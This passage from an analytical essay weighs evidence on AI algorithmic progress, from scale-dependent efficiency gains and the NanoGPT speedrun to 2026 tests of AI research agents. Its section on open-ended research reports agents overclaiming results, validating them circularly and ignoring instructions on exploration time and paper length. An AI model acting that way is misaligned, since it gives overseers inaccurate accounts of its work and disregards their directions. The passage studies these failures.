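A second change also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. With ten times the computing power, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using Chinchilla's formula, though they don't know how many developers had followed the earlier advice.

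| Change | Gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023 | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is about half the 6,930-fold gain in an earlier version of the paper and is still very uncertain. The experiments used at most about a ten-thousandth of the computing power of a large 2023 training run. If the difference between the two networks' rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves matched the experiments at one point. The LSTM may also have done worse than it could, because few researchers have worked out how to train very large ones. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of the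 calculation, so the shares are more reliable than the total.

This share could even be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain also grows with scale, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

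### Small improvements in data

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reconsidered his smooth estimate. His best guess now is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models with fairly similar architectures. He suspects that better training data and scale-dependent changes explain most of the difference.

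He has two main doubts about relying on scale alone. The first is that Gundlach's team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The second is that AI capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued from experience that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Their comparison begins after the transformer was introduced, so it measures gains made while refining one approach.

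Most of the data gains came from better ways of selecting text from the same web archive. This is hill-climbing, since engineers can change a filter, train a small model and keep the change if it helps. Patel and Han warn that the archive is finite, which limits the gains from selection. They also note that measures of efficiency understate the value of model design, because many design changes made larger training runs possible.

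### A public climb

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun documents one climb step by step. Entrants train a language model with 124 million weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible. They can change almost anything except the training text. The contest's page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), lists the records and the changes behind them, starting with a 45-minute run from May 2024. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) counts 77 records by March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes. Four of the 77 are credited to AI agents alongside people.

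Each row of the table covers roughly one halving of the time.

| Record time in minutes | Period | Records needed | Average reduction per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 22.3 | 4.5 months, to October 2024 | 3 | 21% |
| 22.3 to 10.8 | 23 days, to November 2024 | 4 | 17% |
| 10.8 to 5.03 | 16 days, to November 2024 | 4 | 17% |
| 5.03 to 2.81 | 9 months, to August 2025 | 16 | 3.6% |
| 2.81 to 1.43 | 7 months, to March 2026 | 49 | 1.4% |

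The gain per record shrank by a factor of about 15. Progress per month held up better, and the last halving took less time than the one before, because people set records much more often. Nobody has published how many hours the work took, so we can't calculate the returns to effort.

The early gains were large partly because the contestants were catching up with existing research. METR classified every record by the origin of its main idea. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new idea, compared with a third of the later records. Over the whole contest, ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and new ideas 1.6 times. Progress therefore slowed both because contestants ran out of ideas that were easy to borrow and because new ones became harder to find.

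The contest stalled twice, and the first recovery seems to have come from a single idea. Nobody set a record between June and October 2024. Then Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon, a new optimizer that cut the time by 21%, and within seven weeks the record was five times as fast as that. This resembles the pattern Kauffman and Levin described, in which a rare leap is followed by a burst of climbing.

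But most of the burst came from other changes. Mostly familiar architectural improvements together cut the time by 32%, and switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, cut it by 30%. Both reductions were larger than Muon's, and there is no obvious reason why either would have needed Muon. Muon may have helped mainly by attracting contestants.

Many small improvements ended the second stall. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. Contestants set 17 records between July and October, none of which cut the time by more than 4%.

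However, the contest's rules favour small steps. Every record has to beat the last one immediately, so a promising but slower design gets no credit. Because the size is fixed, the contest also misses designs that are better only at larger scale. And the list leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how much work it took to find the successful ones.

Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan's team applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion weights and matched GPT-2's performance on a common benchmark, cutting the cost by a factor of 2.5 compared with the original program. By then, the training time for the small model had fallen by a factor of about 3.5. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model.

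Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But METR cites two analyses in which the number of calculations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 20- to 40-fold in total. Much of the rest of the speedup came from getting more calculations per second out of the same chips, which has a natural limit. Patel and Han found a similar rate of 1.57-fold a year. These rates are much lower than the roughly threefold a year in Ho's 2024 study, as we would expect if many of the gains appear only at large scale.

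### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. To train these models, engineers give them problems whose answers a program can check, then use reinforcement learning to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Forethought's article calls this probably the largest single leap in AI performance in the last few years. Epoch AI's article estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to using roughly ten times more computing power in training. The models also cost much more to run.

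There is a good case that researchers reached reasoning models by climbing. The underlying network was still a transformer. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to fit language models to people's preferences, and by 2022 researchers knew that models often answer better when asked to reason step by step. That year, a method called STaR trained a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. Each of these advances was useful by itself, so researchers could have made them all without passing through a worse design.

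However, the combination probably worked well only once models were good enough, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If a model solves a typical problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 0.6% chance of producing a correct answer in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, the chance is 99.9%. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought's article also says the method probably depends on scale, but calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

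If so, the landscape changed. A design that would have been poor in 2019 was very good five years later, because the models it started from had improved. Researchers had to try the idea again, or on a larger scale, at the right time, but they didn't have to see further to find it. In Chalmers's picture, by contrast, a designer moves across a fixed landscape.

### When a leap consists of small steps

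The transformer also had predecessors. Researchers added attention, its central mechanism, to recurrent translation networks in 2014. Residual connections followed in 2015 and layer normalization in 2016. The transformer combined these parts and removed the recurrence. It was a long way from a plain LSTM but much closer to the recurrent networks with attention already in use.

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with a plain, single-layer LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Their 72% therefore measures the value of the whole change, whether researchers made it in one leap or many small steps. To find out which it was, someone would have to build the designs in between and test whether each was better than the last.

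Even then, the answer could depend on the order of the steps. If a designer removes the recurrence from a network with attention, the network loses most of its information about word order and gets worse. If the designer first adds a separate signal for each word's position, which should do little harm, removing the recurrence may improve the network, so the same change can look like a gentle climb rather than a leap across a valley.

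A large gain also doesn't require a distant design. Rebalancing model size and data changed only two numbers, yet it produced a 3.7-fold gain. The developers could have found it by hill-climbing if they had run enough large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. This reasonably describes where the gains came from, but we can infer little from it about how far researchers had to jump to get them.

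### Why a smooth curve can mislead

A curve can be smooth even if discoveries are rare, because a single scale-dependent discovery keeps raising efficiency as computing power grows. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, assuming the constant twofold gain. The series includes no new discoveries, so the growth comes entirely from larger training runs.

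The estimated growth rate depends as much on the starting date as on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues' total works out to 2.1-fold growth in efficiency a year from 2012 to 2023. If we count only the gains that came after the transformer in 2017, efficiency grew 9.6-fold in six years, or about 46% a year.

Because some gains depend on scale, r may be lower than past data suggest once computing power stops growing. Forethought used figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper to calculate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months at a fixed, small scale, instead of every 7. Most of even that slower improvement came from the transformer. Ho concludes that existing estimates of r overstate the returns to research, and he now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before.

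Other evidence suggests a higher r. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing capability level fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. His figures include improvements made after initial training, which Ho's 2024 study left out. But some of this catching up comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which doesn't help a company at the frontier in the same way.

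Forethought's article adds that larger computers may make new kinds of algorithms worth using, as they seem to have done for reasoning models. An explosion that began with much more computing power than researchers have had so far might therefore lead to better hills than the past record suggests, though nobody can estimate how much better because those hills haven't been found.

Large changes are too rare for any average to be reliable. If changes as valuable as the transformer arrive independently and at a constant rate, one such change in 11 years is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from one every two years to one every four centuries. A smooth curve fitted to those 11 years turns that single event into a steady annual rate, and a forecast based on the curve assumes that rate will continue.

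## What AI research agents find: small improvements or new approaches

A forecast based on past progress also assumes that AI systems will find the same ratio of large changes to small ones as people did. In 2026, AI agents did enough research for us to start checking this assumption. They mostly found small improvements to designs that already worked, though newer models got much further than older ones.

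### How much of the research agents do

The share of research and development that AI agents complete with only high-level human supervision is a better measure of automation than the share of code they write, because people may still decide what the code is for. Chan and colleagues report that agents completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development this way in March 2026 and 26% in August.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Until June 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked fewer total hours than its staff. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

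AI has sped up research less than one might expect from these hours. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the spring, its staff had estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Both estimates could be right if people now produce much more but still have to wait for experiments and decisions.

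Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic argues that the ability to refine existing designs could advance AI a great deal, because ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. This probably describes how researchers spend their time, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gains in efficiency to one large change, from LSTMs to transformers. Agents that could only refine existing designs might therefore miss most of the gains, even if they could do most of the work researchers do.

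### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. An agent is like a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple.

Let s be the share of apples within the robot's reach, and let H and A be the amounts spent on people and on agents. The share of apples still on the tree is then

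s × e<sup>−hH−aA</sup> + (1 − s) × e<sup>−hH</sup>,

where h and a measure how quickly people and agents find apples for a given amount of money. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high apples, which only people can pick. More spending on agents shrinks the first term towards zero but has no effect on the second.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find those ten times as quickly as people do for the same money (h = 0.1 and a = 1). The table shows the share of apples picked.

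| Units spent | Agents only | People only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 38% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% | 57% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| 10 | 60% | 63% | 79% |
| 20 | 60% | 86% | 92% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them after about nine units of spending. With any budget above 2.6 units, the best plan is to spend 2.6 on agents and the rest on people, because by that point the agents have picked 93% of the low apples and additional money achieves more when spent on people.

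This differs from the growth equation, in which agents add to the supply of research labour. That equation describes past progress with one number, the level of technology, so it doesn't matter who made which improvements, whereas in the apple-picking model it does matter. An agent may improve a program as much as a week of human work would, but running it again on the same program achieves much less, because the first run found most of what the agent can find. A new AI model brings a jump in progress, after which research returns to its earlier rate, whereas in the growth equation additional labour speeds up research permanently.

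An estimate of r above 1 from human research therefore doesn't guarantee that agents would have the same returns. The returns to a particular model's work fall towards zero, however high they were for earlier human researchers.

Agents could still sustain progress by themselves if the apples they pick make the next robot taller. Suppose each apple adds k centimetres to the next robot's reach, and the tree has d apples per centimetre just above the current robot's reach. A robot that is 10 centimetres taller than the last can pick 10 × d more apples, so its successor will be 10 × d × k centimetres taller than it is. If d × k is 1.5, the gains grow from 10 to 15 to 22.5 centimetres. If it is 0.5, they shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5, as in the halving series. So the outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' reach. Nobody has measured this, and Cunningham and Shetty present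 the calculation only as a proof of concept.

The model defines a low apple as one that agents can pick, so we can't tell in advance which apples are low. It also assumes that human discoveries don't bring new apples within reach, although Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they do. A new optimizer, for example, gives agents many new settings to tune. But researchers can test the model's prediction that a given agent will make quick progress and then stall.

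### What agents find by climbing

One of the simplest tests is autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It is almost pure hill-climbing. A coding agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better, and then tries another.

Karpathy let an agent run for two days on code that he had already tuned by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped, which also made a somewhat larger model 11% faster to train. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. On average, each successful change took about 35 attempts to find and saved about 0.6% of the training time. Most of these changes adjusted existing parts of the design. Karpathy said that the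 improvements were real and that he had missed them, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. He also found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

The company Recursive went further with a system that runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results on three benchmarks in June 2026:

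| Task | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the best small model in five minutes (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Finish the NanoGPT speedrun | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Write fast code for chips (1 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first result is the most impressive, because the previous best came from dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive's solution needed about 1.3 times less training to match Karpathy's original overnight result. The system changed the architecture, the optimizer, the attention mechanism and several other things, and the company says no single change was responsible. One of the largest gains came from a richer memory for short stretches of text, which extended a feature already in the code.

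Cunningham and Shetty point out that agents' contributions to the speedrun look shallow compared with the best human ones. Two of the records credited to agents cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, far less than Muon did. However, the agents arrived after most of the large gains had been made, and people's improvements at that stage were about as small.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test, from August 2026, of 18 AI models on a version of the speedrun. In this version, entrants try to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible, mainly by improving the optimizer. The agents all started from a training run that took 3,290 steps, had no internet access and worked for up to about nine days. The human record was 2,600 steps. The table shows how much of that gap six of the models closed.

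| Model | After one day | Best result | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

These results partly support the apple-picking model. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day but only about 37 a day after that. Opus 5 also got much further than Opus 4.8 in about the same time, as a taller robot would. But Fable 5 kept finding improvements, and it saved about as many steps in the following week as on the first day. The comparison is rough, because Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run for each model, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

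Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models had similar ideas and that the best models were better experimenters. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one failed run, or mistook a bug in their own code for evidence against it. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and went back to ideas that had failed earlier, in case other changes had made them useful. Opus 5 achieved one of its records by retuning a setting it had already tried.

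Fable 5 also got past some of the limits of one-step climbing. When no single change helped any more, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. A designer could get from 111 to 100 in the three-part landscape the same way. This leap is very short, but a climber that accepts only immediate improvements can't make it.

### Keeping many designs instead of one

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues tested another way to escape a poor hill. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that modifies its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier agents, chooses one to modify, tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works properly. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

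For comparison, the researchers ran a version that kept no archive and always modified the latest agent. It made much less progress, because one bad change could hold back all the agents that followed. In the full version, some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents, so a search that continued only from improvements would have abandoned that line.

This is good evidence that a broad search can beat a narrow one, but weaker evidence for leaping, because each new agent was still an edited copy of an old one. The archive let the machine climb several hills at once and return to an earlier point when a route failed. Part of its advantage probably came from being able to undo mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that some parts of the search process never changed, so the machine did not improve every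 part of how it improved itself.

Recursive's system builds on similar ideas, and one of its experiments shows how much the starting point can matter. The company ran the five-minute task from the usual starting code and also from a plain transformer with a standard optimizer. From the plain transformer, the system lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the best result from the community of people and agents. It reached a clearly better 0.9109 from the usual code, so a broad search made up for most, but not all, of the worse start. Recursive also warns that the models may have already known many of the community's techniques, so the system may have remembered some improvements rather than discovered them.

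A newer system, Weco's AIDE2 (2026), applies the same kind of selection to the research process. According to Kirgis and colleagues, it changes the tools and instructions that an automated research agent uses, tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that score better. If the gains carry over to other work, later searches become more productive. But this is still hill-climbing, and it needs a score at every step.

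### When every idea has to be new

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a May 2026 experiment that separated refining known methods from inventing new ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same optimizer contest for two weeks, this time with access to other people's work, and ran about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990, and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950.

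They did this by tuning and combining methods that people had published. Contestants posted several of the most important parts while the agents were working, and the agents often failed to check for new posts. Opus 4.7 found one of the best parts only because the researchers had to restart the model.

In one stage of the experiment, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the starting point.

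This is the most direct evidence that the agents of spring 2026 could make small improvements but not find new approaches, though it is not conclusive. Nobody gave human researchers the same task, and most of their new ideas would probably have failed too. The agents also tested some new optimizers without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, so some of the rejected ideas may have deserved more work.

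By August, stronger models had still not clearly moved beyond small improvements. None of Prime Intellect's 153 later runs produced a fundamentally new method, not even those in which Fable 5 came close to the human record. The company could not tell whether this was because of the models' limits or the contest's rules, which favour small steps.

### Open-ended research

A speedrun has one number to improve, but many research questions don't. An Anthropic project from April 2026 fell between the two. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed all the experiments.

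Anthropic measured success as the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. This shows that agents can do more than adjust settings when they have a clear score. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is a serious problem if the goal is to design a better successor.

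Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the main question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model differ from the data it was designed for. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 for its own running costs and separate computing power for experiments.

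The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. But they had underestimated the agents' engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help.

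Their failures had more to do with judgment. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the graders' own early ideas, so the agents could identify promising approaches that went beyond small improvements. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the project on personalities, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with about 110 hours left, argued that no detector of the required kind could exist.

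After that, the agents mostly refined what they had. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their papers were not good enough, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

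The agents briefly tried several new approaches, the distant hills of the landscape, and then went back to the easiest one. Because they started with their most ambitious idea and rejected one after another, they tended to end up with the least interesting. They needed the patience to keep developing a promising idea through early failures and the judgment to recognize which failures were final, and having more ideas would not have helped much.

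Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents. The model found better data but made most of the same mistakes. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test the best one properly.

The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they acknowledge. They also could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The low scores are probably reliable, but they apply to the models of mid-2026 and are little evidence of how fast this kind of ability is improving.

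*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a broader study, found related problems in 800 attempts by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 100 research tasks. The agents claimed more than their evidence supported in 78% of the attempts and validated their results in a circular way in 69%. Such errors matter more for leaping than for climbing. In a speedrun, a fixed test quickly exposes a false claim. But an agent that has to decide for itself whether a new approach works can continue with a bad one if it exaggerates a success, or abandon a good one if it exaggerates a failure.

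AI models' research judgment seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, released five months later, 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had made mistakes, these results don't show that the models have better judgment than its researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, although it concerns choosing the next step in a project rather than choosing a project.

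### What mathematics can and cannot show

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had left open for decades, but these results may be weaker evidence of leaps than they seem. Early in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described how AI had helped to solve about fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, with some six hundred remaining. In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quote, he compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high in a mountain range. They could reach the tops of the lowest walls, and he expected the next big advance in the models to bring a few more within reach.

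Tao also said that mathematicians usually climb step by step and leave markers that help others continue, whereas the AI tools either solved a problem or failed, and left little behind when they failed. By his account, AI is better at jumping than at climbing, which is the opposite of what the speedruns suggest. Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that agents are good at climbing small hills and worse at finding distant ones.

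Differences in how each field checks an answer help reconcile the two views. A person or a computer can check a finished proof without knowing how its author found it. An AI system can therefore attempt many jumps, discard the failures and keep one success, so it needs a much less accurate map than a designer who can make only a few attempts.

We also can't infer what kind of search was used from the fact that a famous problem was solved. A proof may contain a new idea, or it may combine known techniques in a new way. Such a combination can still count as a leap if the result is far from earlier work, as the transformer was from a plain LSTM. Chalmers's argument depends more on AI systems being able to reach distant solutions than on their inventing every part of them.

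But designing AI systems is only partly like proving theorems. A correct proof stays correct, but a new architecture may work at one size and not at another, so a company has to test it at several sizes. It can't do this for thousands of speculative designs. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can make leaps when results are easy to check, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the few leaps worth testing when tests are expensive.

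Some parts of AI research are closer to mathematics than others. Anyone can quickly measure whether code gives the right output and how long it takes to run. In June 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to propose and select programs, had sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. It had also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have more trouble with pretraining, where it takes a long time and a lot of computing power to learn whether a change will work at full scale. The transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data were changes of that kind.
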